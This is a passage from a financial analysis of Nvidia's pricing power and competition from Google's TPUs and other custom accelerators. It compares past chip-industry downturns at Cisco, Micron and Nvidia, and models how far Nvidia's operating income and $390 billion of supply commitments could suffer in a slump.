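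Microsoft and Meta have their own accelerators but rely more heavily on Nvidia. OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, is only just arriving. On the August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya mentioned OpenAI's claims that Jalapeño was better than Blackwell, but by then Nvidia had started shipping Blackwell's successor.

Google's TPU is the most mature alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. Google has used TPUs in its data centres since 2015 and trains its best models on them. A lab outside Google can build leading models on several kinds of chip at once, as Anthropic does with TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs.

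### Are the alternatives cheaper?

Vendors' comparisons tend to favour their own products. Amazon, for instance, advertised Trainium2 as 30% to 40% better value than Nvidia's Hopper GPUs on its cloud, where Amazon sets the prices of both. MLPerf, the industry's best-known independent benchmark, measures speed but not cost.

In November 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of owning and running Google's and Nvidia's AI systems, including servers, networking and power. For Google itself, a chip of its latest TPU generation, Ironwood, cost about 44% less than one of Nvidia's first Blackwell chips, which has a similar top speed on paper. An outside customer renting from Google would still pay about 30% less, after Google took a profit.

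This is good evidence that Google can do much of its work more cheaply without Nvidia. It is weaker evidence for other buyers, because how much useful work they get from a chip depends on their own models, software and engineers. The comparison also predates Vera Rubin, which could close the gap until the next TPU arrives if it achieves even a fraction of the thirtyfold gain that Nvidia claims.

### One platform for every model

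Huang replied to Arya that Nvidia is "building something very different". He said many custom accelerators are "inference-specific chips for one cloud or one service" (inference means running a finished model), whereas Nvidia's systems can prepare data and train, refine and run models, and are available in every cloud. They run all kinds of models, so a $60 billion data centre should stay useful even if AI researchers change direction. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain customers for a long time, partly because they will want to offer their services in places where they have no data centres of their own.

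The flexibility of Nvidia's chips is most valuable to companies that rent out computing. A neocloud doesn't know what its next tenant will want to run, so CUDA is the safest choice. Nvidia expects about half of its data-centre business to come from neoclouds, businesses and governments, few of which would design their own chips.

But Huang's description does not fit the TPU, which Google uses for both training and inference. Flexibility is also worth less to a lab with a few huge, predictable jobs. If it spends billions of dollars a year answering questions with one family of models, it can buy a cheaper chip for that work and keep Nvidia's for everything else.

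Nvidia cites the high rents for its older GPUs as proof that its products keep their value. But a Google executive said in late 2025 that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were also in use around the clock, so the shortage may explain both the high rents and the constant use of old TPUs.

### A threat that works without a purchase

A buyer can use a custom accelerator to get a better price from Nvidia even if it never installs many. In a simple example, Nvidia sells 1,000 racks a year for $100 each, each rack costs Nvidia $25, and one customer buys 100 of them. The customer says it will buy 40 racks of TPUs instead unless Nvidia gives it 10% off.

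During a shortage, Nvidia can refuse to lower its price for a customer who complains about the cost of 40 racks. Someone else on the waiting list will buy them at full price, and the customer who complained may have to wait longer next time.

Without a waiting list, Nvidia would lose $75 of gross profit on each of the 40 racks, or $3,000 in total. The discount would cost it only $1,000, so Nvidia should agree, and the customer saves $1,000 without buying any TPUs. Nvidia's high margin makes it more vulnerable to this threat because it loses more profit on each lost sale.

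If Nvidia keeps charging every customer the same price, a 10% discount would cost it $10,000, so it would rather lose the $3,000 from one customer. But if five such customers made the same threat, it would stand to lose $15,000, and a general price cut would be cheaper. If it had already committed to buying the parts and couldn't use them elsewhere, it would lose the full $100 per rack, or $20,000 across the five customers. Having so few large buyers therefore matters for Nvidia, because four or five hyperscalers can reach the same conclusion without discussing it, while a thousand small buyers could hardly act alike.

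Large buyers could also delay orders if they had spare machines in their data centres. Today, a cloud company that delays an order loses rental income and its place in the queue. With spare machines, it would lose little by waiting, and a better generation of chips would arrive within a year. Meanwhile, Nvidia's unsold chips would become harder to sell each month.

A vendor can also reward an important customer without cutting its prices. SemiAnalysis argued in its TPU report that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia equipment before using any TPUs, because having an alternative helped it get better terms. SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia prefers investing in labs to cutting prices, because price cuts would reduce its gross margin and alarm shareholders.

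The 30% figure probably overstates the discount. Nvidia gets shares in return for its money, and those shares have gained a lot of value. Its support works like a price cut only to the extent that a lab could not have got the same terms from other investors. Still, Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's leases in Ohio benefit OpenAI without lowering Nvidia's gross margin. Competition may therefore affect Nvidia's financial promises before it affects its published margin.

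### How much of the margin could last?

Nobody can observe what Nvidia would charge in a market with ample supply, but a few comparisons give a rough idea.

Nvidia's gaming chips are one guide to how far margins on AI chips might fall. They benefit from much of the same research, but Nvidia sells them to millions of consumers who can choose AMD or keep their old card. S&P Global (2026) put the gross margin on gaming at 58% in the quarter to July. Another guide is Nvidia's overall gross margin of 62% in fiscal 2020, before the pandemic chip shortage and the AI boom.

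The TPU comparison gives a similar figure. If Nvidia's equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, and a TPU customer pays 30% less overall, Nvidia would have to cut its prices by 45% to match. If its own costs stayed the same, its margin would then be about 55%. This estimate is probably too low, because most customers would pay extra for CUDA and for the freedom to move between clouds.

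All three comparisons have flaws. Gaming cards are simpler products, Nvidia's business in 2020 was very different, and the TPU estimate assumes that both chips do the same amount of useful work. But they suggest that a margin of 55% to 62% is a reasonable guess for Nvidia under ordinary competition. Nvidia would still be charging more than twice its costs, as a company with a better product might. The other 13 to 20 percentage points of its current margin would depend on the shortage and on how few customers can use an alternative today. Nvidia's prices would have to fall by 34% to 44% to eliminate them.

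Such a price cut is unlikely in fiscal 2028 if Nvidia is right that supply will stay short all year. It has already set higher prices for the start of that year. When asked in November about the longer term, its managers said they were confident in their pricing because they sell a complete system, but did not rule out adjusting it in response to competition.

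## What happened to suppliers' profits in earlier chip downturns?

Some chip makers have already been through price cuts of that size. In 2019, revenue from DRAM, the main working memory in computers, fell by 37.5% because of oversupply, according to the market research firm Gartner (2020). Nvidia had slumps in 2018 and 2022, when demand for its graphics cards fell. Each time, its operating income dropped by more than three-quarters.

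The table shows the four largest annual falls in worldwide chip sales since 2000, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade group.

| Year | Sales, $ billion | Previous year, $ billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 139 | 204 | −32% |
| 2009 | 226 | 249 | −9% |
| 2019 | 412 | 469 | −12% |
| 2023 | 527 | 574 | −8% |

Sales can drop faster than annual totals show. According to figures in eWeek's *Semiconductor Sales Down*, the industry sold $10.5 billion of chips in August 2001, 42% less than in August 2000. The 2009 slump looks mild in the table because it was short. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010) shows that sales in December 2009 were 29% higher than a year earlier, so the 2009 total includes both the bottom of the slump and most of the recovery.

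The totals also combine companies that had very different years. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2020 SIA Factbook* (2020) reports that 2019 sales fell by 32.6% for memory chips but only 2.5% for logic chips, which include most special-purpose processors. Memory accounted for about nine-tenths of the industry's lost sales. In 2023 the combined revenue of the 25 largest vendors fell by 14% while Nvidia's chip revenue grew by 56%, according to Gartner (2024). A slump in AI chips could have the opposite effect, reducing Nvidia's revenue while the rest of the industry stays healthy.

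### How the cycle works

Chips take months to make and factories take years to build, so manufacturers have to decide how much to produce long before they know what customers will want. In a boom, deliveries take longer and buyers keep more stock in case they run out. Manufacturers see full order books and expand. The new capacity often opens after demand has weakened, when buyers can get chips quickly and need less stock.

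Suppose a computer maker uses 100 chips a month and keeps three months' supply, or 300 chips. Its sales then fall by 10%, so it needs only 90 chips a month. Because deliveries are now faster, it also wants only two months' supply, or 180 chips, which leaves it with 120 too many. If it uses up the excess over three months, it orders 50 chips a month during that time. The chip maker's sales to this customer fall by half, although the customer's own sales fell by a tenth. Once the excess is gone, orders rise to 90 a month.

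Swings in demand usually grow with each step up the supply chain, away from the consumer, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment are one step further from the consumer than chip makers. Equipment sales fell by 41% in 2001, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002), and by 46% in 2009, when chip sales fell by 9%. Morris Chang, then chairman of the foundry TSMC, told the Wall Street Journal during the 2009 slump that "the guy at the rearmost end suffers the most", a remark quoted in *Propagation of Cascades in Complex Networks* (2011).

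Long lead times cause much of the swing in suppliers' orders. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) simulates a chip supply chain and finds that cutting the foundry's lead time from 12 weeks to 8 reduces the swings by about 90%, while removing the distributor's contribution reduces them by only 11%. The exact numbers depend on the model. The bullwhip effect was also 155 times as severe with real industry sales data as with the smooth artificial demand that such models often use, so planners who rely on smooth demand could underestimate the swings.

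TechInsights' *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* argues that the triggers of chip downturns always come from demand, and that the long lag between investment and output makes the downturns worse. It finds little correlation between heavy spending before a downturn and the downturn's depth, which challenges the common industry view that companies cause busts by building too many factories. The two explanations are easier to reconcile than TechInsights suggests, because an unexpected fall in demand does more harm to a company that has just committed itself to growth, as Cisco had.

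### Cisco in 2001

Cisco, which makes the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, is not a chip company, but its position in 2000 was much like Nvidia's today. It was the leading supplier of equipment for a huge technology build-out, it was short of components, and it outsourced most of its manufacturing.

Cisco's sales peaked at $6.75 billion in the quarter to January 2001 and fell to $4.73 billion in the next quarter. The table is calculated from the results that Cisco (2001) published in May 2001, and excludes special charges and acquisition costs.

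| $ billion | Average of the two quarters to January 2001 | Quarter to April 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.63 | 4.73 | −29% |
| Cost of sales | 2.48 | 2.15 | −13% |
| Operating expenses | 2.54 | 2.49 | −2% |
| Operating income | 1.62 | 0.08 | −95% |

Cisco's quarterly revenue fell by $1.9 billion, but its costs fell by less than $0.4 billion. It was still paying nearly all its engineers and salespeople, and its manufacturing overheads did not fall in line with its shipments. It announced 8,500 job cuts in April, but these had hardly begun to reduce its costs.

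Cisco's downturn came from customers buying fewer machines and had little to do with prices. Its annual report gives a "standard margin", which leaves out overheads, write-offs and some other adjustments. In the Americas, its largest market, this margin was 73.0% for the year to July 2001 and 72.8% the year before.

Cisco also took special charges of $2.25 billion for components it no longer expected to use, including some it had only promised to buy, and $1.17 billion for job cuts, empty offices and failed acquisitions. The component charge reduced the quarter's gross margin from about 55% to 7%. After all charges, Cisco had an operating loss of $3.8 billion.

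Cisco explained in its annual report that earlier shortages had led it to stock up on components with long lead times and sign purchase commitments for others. Its efforts to avoid disappointing customers in 2000 thus led to the charge in 2001. Suppliers did not always hold Cisco to the full amount. By July, it had settled purchase commitments for which it had set aside $329 million, and found that it could release $129 million of that. It had therefore paid about 61 cents for each dollar set aside.

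Cisco also owned shares in other technology companies. Its unrealised gains on listed shares shrank by $5.76 billion over the year, more than twice the inventory charge. Accounting rules at the time kept most of that decline out of the income statement, where Nvidia now reports such gains and losses.

The downturn surprised Cisco's managers. Chief executive John Chambers said that annual growth in orders had gone from more than 70% in November 2000 to minus 30% within months, perhaps "the fastest deceleration any company of our size has ever experienced". In its April 2001 warning to investors, Cisco (2001) still expected its part of the industry to grow by 30% to 50% a year in the long run. But its annual sales fell to $18.9 billion and stayed there for two years.

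Cisco's profit recovered much sooner than its sales. Its gross margin was 63.1% a year after the crash, and it earned net income of $3.6 billion in fiscal 2003, compared with $2.7 billion in fiscal 2000 on almost identical sales. It had cut its costs to fit a smaller business. Quarterly sales did not pass their January 2001 peak until 2006, when the purchase of Scientific Atlanta, a maker of cable-television equipment, added to them.

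### Memory makers in 2018–19 and 2022–23

Memory prices fall harder than prices in any other part of the chip industry. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's DRAM, and a buyer can usually replace one company's chips with another's. All three own their factories. A factory costs almost as much to own when idle as when running, so each company has a reason to keep producing as long as the price covers materials and power. When demand weakens, they compete for the remaining orders, and prices can fall below the full cost of production.

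In 2017 and 2018, cloud companies were building data centres quickly and memory was scarce. Some investors argued that the industry's boom-and-bust cycle was over because so few DRAM makers were left. Micron's revenue reached $8.4 billion in the quarter to August 2018, at a gross margin of 61%. Nine months later, its quarterly revenue had fallen 43% to $4.8 billion. Its operating income continued to fall until the quarter to February 2020, when it was $0.4 billion, down from $4.4 billion at the peak.

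Lower prices could explain nearly all of the fall in Micron's margin. At a 61% margin, chips that sell for $100 cost $39 to make. If their price falls by 43% to $57 and the cost stays the same, the margin falls to 32%, compared with Micron's 27%. Industry volumes also point to lower prices. The area of silicon wafers shipped worldwide fell by just 7% in 2019, according to the trade group SEMI, while memory revenue fell by about a third. That comparison is rough, because the wafers were for all kinds of chips and the amount of memory on each wafer rises every year.

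SK Hynix fared about as badly in 2019. Its revenue fell by a third, from 40.4 trillion to 27.0 trillion won, and its operating income fell by 87%, from 20.8 trillion to 2.7 trillion won.

The next bust was worse. People had bought computers and phones during the pandemic and did not need new ones in 2022, and the companies that made these devices had too many chips in stock. Micron's quarterly revenue fell from $8.6 billion in mid-2022 to $3.7 billion in early 2023. Its gross margin fell from 47% to minus 33%, and its operating income of $3.0 billion became an operating loss of $2.3 billion.

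A $1.4 billion write-down of stock accounts for part of that loss. A company has to value its stock at no more than it expects to sell it for, and memory prices had fallen below Micron's costs. But even without the write-down, the gross margin would have been only about 6%. Write-downs also raise the margin a company reports when it later sells the stock, because it has already taken the loss.

Micron gave some warning of the downturn when it reported record results in June 2022. It forecast revenue of $7.2 billion for the next quarter, about $2 billion less than analysts had expected, but revenue came to only $6.6 billion. Its quarterly revenue passed the 2022 peak in late 2024, and its operating income passed its own 2022 peak in the summer of 2025, when AI companies were buying large amounts of memory.

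### Nvidia and the cryptocurrency miners

Some cryptocurrencies pay people to run the calculations that secure their networks, which is called mining. Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards worked well for mining Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Miners bought the cards in large numbers as Ether's price rose from about $10 at the start of 2017 to more than $1,400 in January 2018. The price fell in the spring of 2018, and mining stopped being worthwhile for many miners.

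Nvidia sells most gaming cards through other manufacturers, distributors and shops, so its own sales did not drop at once. Cards first piled up at these companies, and Nvidia then had to ship far fewer while they sold their stock. Its gaming revenue fell from $1.76 billion in the quarter to October 2018 to $0.95 billion in the next, though there is no sign that gamers' interest fell nearly as much.

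Between the quarters ending in April 2018 and January 2019, Nvidia's revenue fell by 31%, from $3.2 billion to $2.2 billion, and its operating income fell by 77%, from $1.3 billion to $0.3 billion. Nvidia therefore lost about a dollar of operating income for each dollar of revenue it lost. Its cost of goods sold fell by about $140 million, even after a $128 million charge for surplus memory and other parts, but its operating expenses rose by about the same amount because it kept hiring engineers. Nvidia had also taken a $57 million charge in the October quarter for older chips that cryptocurrency miners no longer wanted.

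In November 2018, when Nvidia already knew about the unsold cards, it forecast revenue of $2.7 billion for the quarter to January. Actual revenue was 18% lower. Quarterly revenue returned to its previous peak in mid-2020, a little over two years after first reaching it, helped by pandemic demand and the newly acquired Mellanox.

Investors sued Nvidia in 2018, and the case is still going. Led by a Swedish fund manager and a Dutch pension fund, they allege that Nvidia and Jensen Huang hid how much the company depended on cryptocurrency miners. Nvidia had launched a mining card in May 2017 and reported its sales separately from gaming. The investors say that this made the gaming business look safe, but that almost two-thirds of Nvidia's cryptocurrency revenue came from GeForce cards counted as gaming. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude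 and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026) sets out these allegations and the statements they are based on.

In August 2017, for instance, Huang told analysts that the special card served "the large majority of the cryptocurrency demand", though he added that small miners also bought GeForce cards. A year later, when an analyst asked about excess stock, he answered, "We are the masters at managing our channel". Three months after that, Nvidia cut its forecast, citing a "sharp falloff in crypto demand", and its shares fell 28.5% in two trading sessions.

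The order, issued on 25 March 2026, lets everyone who bought Nvidia shares between August 2017 and November 2018 sue as one class. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true, and criticised the plaintiffs for leaving out some of Huang's hedging when they quoted him. The trial court had earlier dismissed the claims, but in 2023 an appeals court revived those against Nvidia and Huang, though not those against Colette Kress. Separately, Nvidia paid $5.5 million in 2022 to settle a regulator's charge that it had not disclosed how much mining contributed to its gaming growth. The company neither admitted nor denied the charge.

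Whoever wins, the episode shows how hard it is to judge demand when a supplier sells through other companies. Either Nvidia knew who was buying the cards and investors did not, or Nvidia based its own forecasts on a guess. Much of its data-centre revenue now also passes through server makers, but Nvidia can more easily tell who ends up with a $3 million rack than who buys a $300 card.

### Nvidia in 2022

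Four years later Nvidia had a similar but larger downturn. Demand from gamers stuck at home and a second cryptocurrency mining boom had made graphics cards scarce in 2020 and 2021, and Nvidia had ordered heavily from its suppliers. Then people began spending less time at home, inflation left them with less to spend, and Ether's price collapsed. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining.

Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 44% in the quarter to July 2022, from $3.6 billion to $2.0 billion. Its total revenue was $6.7 billion, 17% below its forecast of $8.1 billion. Operating income was $0.5 billion, down from $3.2 billion the quarter before, a figure that excludes a one-off charge for Nvidia's failed attempt to buy the chip designer Arm.

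Write-downs caused about half of the fall in profit. Nvidia took $1.34 billion of charges that quarter, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to need. Without them, its gross margin would have been about 63%, two points lower than before, instead of 43.5%. Most of the rest of the fall in profit came from lost sales. Nvidia also helped its partners to reduce card prices, so some of the lost revenue was in effect a price cut.

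Nvidia took a further $0.7 billion charge in the next quarter, mainly because it expected to sell fewer data-centre chips in China. Its revenue for fiscal 2023 was almost unchanged from the year before, at $27.0 billion, but its operating income fell by 58%, from $10.0 billion to $4.2 billion.

The recovery was quick. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the quarter to July 2023 Nvidia's revenue was $13.5 billion, above its previous peak of $8.3 billion. Data-centre sales drove the recovery, growing by several times the amount that gaming revenue had lost. Gaming revenue was still about a third below its peak.

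### The H20 and the Chinese market

In 2025 Nvidia lost a market because the US government began to require licences for the H20, while its other customers wanted more chips than ever. Nvidia first estimated that surplus stock and purchase commitments would cost it $5.5 billion. The final charge was $4.5 billion because it could use some of the materials in other products.

In the affected quarter, Nvidia's revenue rose 12% from the previous quarter to $44.1 billion, but its operating income fell 10%, from $24.0 billion to $21.6 billion. Without the charge, operating income would have risen by about 9%. The results for the affected quarter are calculated by subtraction from half-year figures in Nvidia's filings.

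The lost sales were larger than the charge. Nvidia said it had been unable to deliver $2.5 billion of H20 orders in that quarter and would lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next. Even so, two quarters later its revenue was 29% higher and its operating income was $36.0 billion. Customers in the rest of the world wanted Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was selling every one it could get.

*Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) helps explain why the H20 stock was worth so little. In its model, uncertain supply and demand can cut a company's profits by more than three-quarters if the company designs each chip for one use. The H20 was a chip of that kind. Nvidia had deliberately limited its performance, so few customers who could buy something better wanted it. Any AI company could use a Vera Rubin rack, but the rack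 has no obvious use outside AI.

### The cases compared

The table uses quarterly figures. It shows each measure's fall from its own peak to its own low, because operating income and revenue often reach their lows at different times.

| Case | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating income, $ billion | Main stock charge, $ billion | Time for revenue to pass its old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2001 | −36% | 62% to 7% | 1.6 to −3.8 (0.1 before special charges) | 2.25 | 5 years |
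| Micron, 2018–20 | −43% | 61% to 27% | 4.4 to 0.4 | none of note | nearly 4 years |
| Micron, 2022–23 | −57% | 47% to −33% | 3.0 to −2.3 | 1.4 | 2½ years |
| Nvidia, 2018–19 | −31% | 65% to 55% | 1.3 to 0.3 | 0.1 | just over 2 years |
| Nvidia, 2022 | −28% | 66% to 44% | 3.2 to 0.5 | 1.3 | just over 1 year |
| Nvidia's H20, 2025 | no fall | 73% to 61% | 24.0 to 21.6 | 4.5 | no fall |

In the five cases where revenue fell, it fell by 28% to 57%, and operating income fell by at least 77%. Nvidia in 2022 and Cisco each lost most of their operating income in a single quarter, while Micron took about a year and a half after 2018. These are some of the worst slumps in the industry, so they help show how bad a downturn can get but are of little use in judging how likely one is.

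Suppliers' profits fell for different reasons, depending on how easily customers could replace their products. Micron's memory chips were interchangeable with its rivals', and most of its losses came from lower prices. Cisco and Nvidia sold products that customers could not easily replace, so they kept their prices up fairly well but sold much less and had to write off parts. In this respect, Nvidia's accelerators today are more like its graphics cards than like memory chips, though custom accelerators are making them easier to replace.

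Hardly anyone predicted the full extent of a fall. Nvidia's two misses, of 17% and 18%, were both in forecasts for a quarter that had already begun. Industry-wide forecasts were no better. Late in 2000 the SIA expected chip sales to grow by 22% the following year. By May 2001 the industry's statistics body, WSTS, expected sales of $177 billion for the year, and by October it had cut that to $139 billion (The Register, 2001). For 2009, however, the SIA overestimated the fall, predicting 21.3% (IEEE Spectrum, *Semicon Industry Group Sees Hope After 2009*, 2009) when sales fell by 9%.

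Statistical models may do somewhat better. Aubry and Renou-Maissant (2014), in *Semiconductor industry cycles*, compared several kinds and found that models which switch between phases of growth and decline can give useful forecasts of turning points. Their data covered decades of ordinary chip sales. The AI accelerator market has grown almost without a break for a few years, so it gives such models few turning points to learn from.

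### What is different now

Nvidia's customers are fewer and richer than those in the earlier cases. Their wealth matters more than their number, because a broad customer base did not protect Cisco. No customer accounted for 10% of Cisco's sales in fiscal 2001, but thousands of companies cut their budgets in the same few months. Many of its telecom customers went bankrupt, which the hyperscalers almost certainly won't. The hyperscalers also install racks soon after delivery, so there is no equivalent of the unsold graphics cards in shops that led Nvidia to misjudge demand in 2018. However, a decision by one hyperscaler can now remove as much revenue as thousands of Cisco's customers could.

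Nvidia also has less revenue from other sources to rely on. It recovered quickly in 2023 and was hardly affected by the loss of sales to China in 2025 because another group of customers wanted its data-centre products. If demand for those products fell everywhere, its other businesses would be too small to make up for it.

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers have grown far faster than its sales. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025* reports commitments of $50.3 billion, nearly all due within about fifteen months. A year later they were $390 billion, spread over several years. That would buy about two years' worth of parts at the level of sales Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028. Longer agreements protect Nvidia from shortages, and it could use the parts later if a slump were short. In a long slump, it could face much larger write-offs than before. Cisco's inventory charge equalled a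 third of its best quarter's revenue, and Nvidia would match that proportion if it had to write off a tenth of its commitments.

Nvidia's suppliers might accept less than the full amount, as some of Cisco's did. But Nvidia depends on one main foundry and three memory makers, and it would need their goodwill when demand returned, so it would probably have to offer them something in exchange, such as larger orders in later years.

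Nvidia's higher margin gives it more protection against lost volume. Cisco kept about $24 of each $100 of sales as operating income, excluding special charges, and Nvidia kept about $40 before both of its slumps. Nvidia now keeps $67. If its revenue fell by 29%, as Cisco's did, and it cut no costs, it would still earn $38 for every $67 it earned before, whereas Cisco was left with almost nothing. A high margin protects much less against lower prices. Micron kept $52 of each $100 in the summer of 2018, more than Cisco or Nvidia had before their slumps, but eighteen months later it kept $9.

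## How far would Nvidia's operating income fall?

If Nvidia sold 30% fewer units than in its latest quarter and nothing else changed, it would lose about a third of its operating income. If it also cut its prices by a fifth and wrote off a small part of what it has promised to buy from suppliers, it would lose about four-fifths. Both estimates come from a simple model of the third quarter of fiscal 2027.

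### A model of one quarter

In that quarter Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, cost of revenue of $29.1 billion and operating expenses of $9.2 billion. In the model, everything Nvidia sells is one product with one price. Cost of revenue varies with the number of units shipped, and operating expenses stay fixed at $9.2 billion.

If Nvidia sells 1% fewer units, its gross profit falls by 1% of $86.7 billion, or $0.87 billion. Operating income falls by the same amount, which is 1.12% of $77.5 billion. Nvidia's operating leverage for lost volume is therefore 1.12, which equals gross profit divided by operating income. A company with no fixed expenses would have a leverage of 1. Leverage was about 2.6 at Cisco before its 2001 crash and about 1.6 at Nvidia before its 2018 slump, because fixed expenses took a much larger share of gross profit in both cases.

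A price cut would reduce operating income more than an equal percentage fall in the number of chips sold, because Nvidia would still have to buy the same parts. If prices fell by 1%, Nvidia would lose $1.16 billion of revenue and save nothing on costs, so operating income would fall by 1.49%.

| $ billion | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Operating expenses | Operating income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
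| Third quarter, actual | 115.8 | 29.1 | 9.2 | 77.5 | |
| Units down 30% | 81.1 | 20.4 | 9.2 | 51.5 | −34% |
| Prices down 20% | 92.6 | 29.1 | 9.2 | 54.3 | −30% |
| Both | 64.8 | 20.4 | 9.2 | 35.3 | −54% |
| Both, plus a write-down of 5% of supply commitments | 64.8 | 39.9 | 9.2 | 15.8 | −80% |

(Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

When units fall by 30%, revenue and cost of revenue also fall by 30%. When prices fall by 20%, the whole $23.2 billion of lost revenue comes out of operating income. Together, the two reduce operating income by slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, because the lower price applies to fewer units. The last row adds a charge of $19.5 billion, 5% of the $390 billion that Nvidia has promised its suppliers.

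That last row covers only the quarter in which Nvidia takes the charge. If Nvidia earned $35.3 billion in each of four quarters before taking the charge once, its operating income for the year would be about $122 billion, 61% less than if all four quarters matched the latest one.

The shakiest assumption is that Nvidia can cut its purchases as fast as its sales fall. If it had to pay for parts for the 30% of units it no longer sold, and never used them, operating income in the first scenario would be $42.8 billion instead of $51.5 billion, a total fall of 45%.

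Operating expenses matter far less. Cutting them by a tenth would save less than $1 billion a quarter, so layoffs could not restore Nvidia's profit. The company would probably keep most of its engineers to stay on its yearly product schedule.

Some of these expenses are hard to cut. Nvidia is under contract to spend $8 billion in fiscal 2028, or $2 billion a quarter, on cloud computing for its own research. In July, employees also held $19.4 billion of share awards that Nvidia had yet to count as an expense. This expense uses no cash, but a fall in the share price would not reduce it, because accounting rules generally fix the cost of such awards on the day the company grants them.

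### Losing one customer, or a quarter of next year's sales

Nvidia's largest direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue in the quarter to July. If it had the same share in the third quarter, it spent $18.5 billion. If this customer bought nothing and nobody else took its place, Nvidia's operating income would fall by $13.9 billion, or 18%, assuming that the lost sales were as profitable as the average and that Nvidia could cancel its orders for the parts. If Nvidia couldn't cancel the orders or reuse the parts, the fall would be 24%. If other buyers took half of the racks and Nvidia could cancel the parts for the rest, the fall would be 9%.

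The last of these is the most realistic while customers are still waiting for racks. Even it may be too pessimistic if the customer is a server maker whose clients can order through another company.

The AI labs that Nvidia expects to support with its own balance sheet are a bigger risk. They would account for about $185 billion of its revenue in fiscal 2028, roughly a quarter of the total. The next table uses Nvidia's forecasts of 75% growth and a gross margin of 72% to 73%. The table's figure of $50 billion for operating expenses, up from about $36 billion in fiscal 2027, is a guess.

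| Fiscal 2028, $ billion | Revenue | Operating income | Change from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's forecast | 742 | 488 | |
| Growth of 44% | 611 | 393 | −20% |
| No sales to supported labs | 557 | 354 | −27% |
| No sales to supported labs, and their parts wasted | 557 | 303 | −38% |

Losing those labs entirely would reduce Nvidia's operating income by $134 billion. That is more than the $122 billion their orders would earn at the forecast's average operating margin, because Nvidia would still have to pay its engineers. But even in the last row, Nvidia's operating income would be 9% higher than the roughly $277 billion it expects for fiscal 2027.

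This result depends on Nvidia's other customers buying as much as planned. That would be unlikely if all the supported labs stopped ordering, since the labs rent from many of those customers. But if the problems were specific to the labs, hyperscalers would probably buy many of the chips instead.

*Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026) reports that analysts expected revenue growth of 44% in fiscal 2028 before Nvidia gave its first forecast for that year, of 70%. The table applies the 44% to the current estimate for fiscal 2027, which gives revenue of $611 billion. Analysts would have seen nothing wrong with that figure as recently as August, but Nvidia has since promised to buy many more parts.

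### $390 billion of promises

The table compares Nvidia's supply commitments with its cost of revenue.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments, $ billion | Cost of revenue in the quarter, $ billion | Quarters of cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | 95.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 20.5 | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

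Nvidia wrote in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* (2026) that it had secured enough supply to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters". By July it was talking about the next several years. Higher memory prices explain some of the increase, because the same quantity of parts now costs more. The agreements signed between July and October must have totalled more than the $111 billion difference, since Nvidia took delivery of some older orders in the meantime.

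The July commitments were for data-centre systems and mainly covered memory and manufacturing facilities. Nvidia published the years in which they fall due, and the next table compares this schedule with the parts Nvidia would use. In the last column, the slump starts in February 2027, with unit sales 30% below the third quarter's.

| Fiscal year | Commitments due, $ billion | Cost of revenue on Nvidia's forecasts | Cost of revenue in a slump |
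|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2027 | 92 | 66 | 66 |
| 2028 | 87 | 204 | 81 |
| 2029 | 88 | no forecast | 81 |
| 2030 and later | 12 | no forecast | 81 a year |

In July, Nvidia had committed to buy $179 billion of parts, less than the roughly $270 billion it will need by January 2028 if its forecasts are right. In the slump it would need only about $147 billion, so it would have to pay for some $30 billion of parts it didn't use, a damaging but manageable excess on top of the $31.6 billion of stock it already had in July.

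Nvidia's October total is harder to judge because there is no similar schedule for it. But the agreements run to the end of the decade, so part of the increase is probably due in later years. The next table shows how long $390 billion of parts would last at different levels of sales.

| Sales in fiscal 2028 | Cost of revenue for the year, $ billion | Years covered by $390 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 75% growth, as forecast | 204 | 1.9 |
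| 30% below that forecast | 143 | 2.7 |
| Same units as in the third quarter | 116 | 3.4 |
| 30% fewer units than in the third quarter | 81 | 4.8 |

The true periods are somewhat longer, because cost of revenue includes gaming chips, warranty repairs and other things that these commitments don't cover.

If the slump lasted until January 2030, Nvidia would use about $280 billion of parts. If all $390 billion fell due by then, it would have a surplus of roughly $110 billion. The model's $19.5 billion write-down therefore assumes that Nvidia could cancel, postpone or reuse more than four-fifths of the surplus. That seems optimistic for a three-year slump but reasonable for one that ends within a year or so.

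Nvidia could have surplus parts even without a slump. With 44% growth in fiscal 2028, it would need about $168 billion of parts, $36 billion less than its own forecast implies. It might then have to ask suppliers to deliver later, even though the year would be its best ever.

### What Nvidia can cancel

Nvidia lets its suppliers buy materials and start work according to criteria it sets. In certain cases it can cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement before it places a firm order, though it warns that changes may cost extra. It doesn't publish how much of the $390 billion is in firm orders. This is probably the most important missing number in any estimate of its losses, because a commitment Nvidia can still cancel for a fee is far less dangerous than a firm order of the same size.

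A supplier will be more willing to renegotiate if it has other profitable uses for its factory. Memory makers can shift some production to chips for phones and ordinary computers. They might be glad to do so at today's prices, but if an AI slump had brought memory prices down, they would want to hold Nvidia to the old terms.

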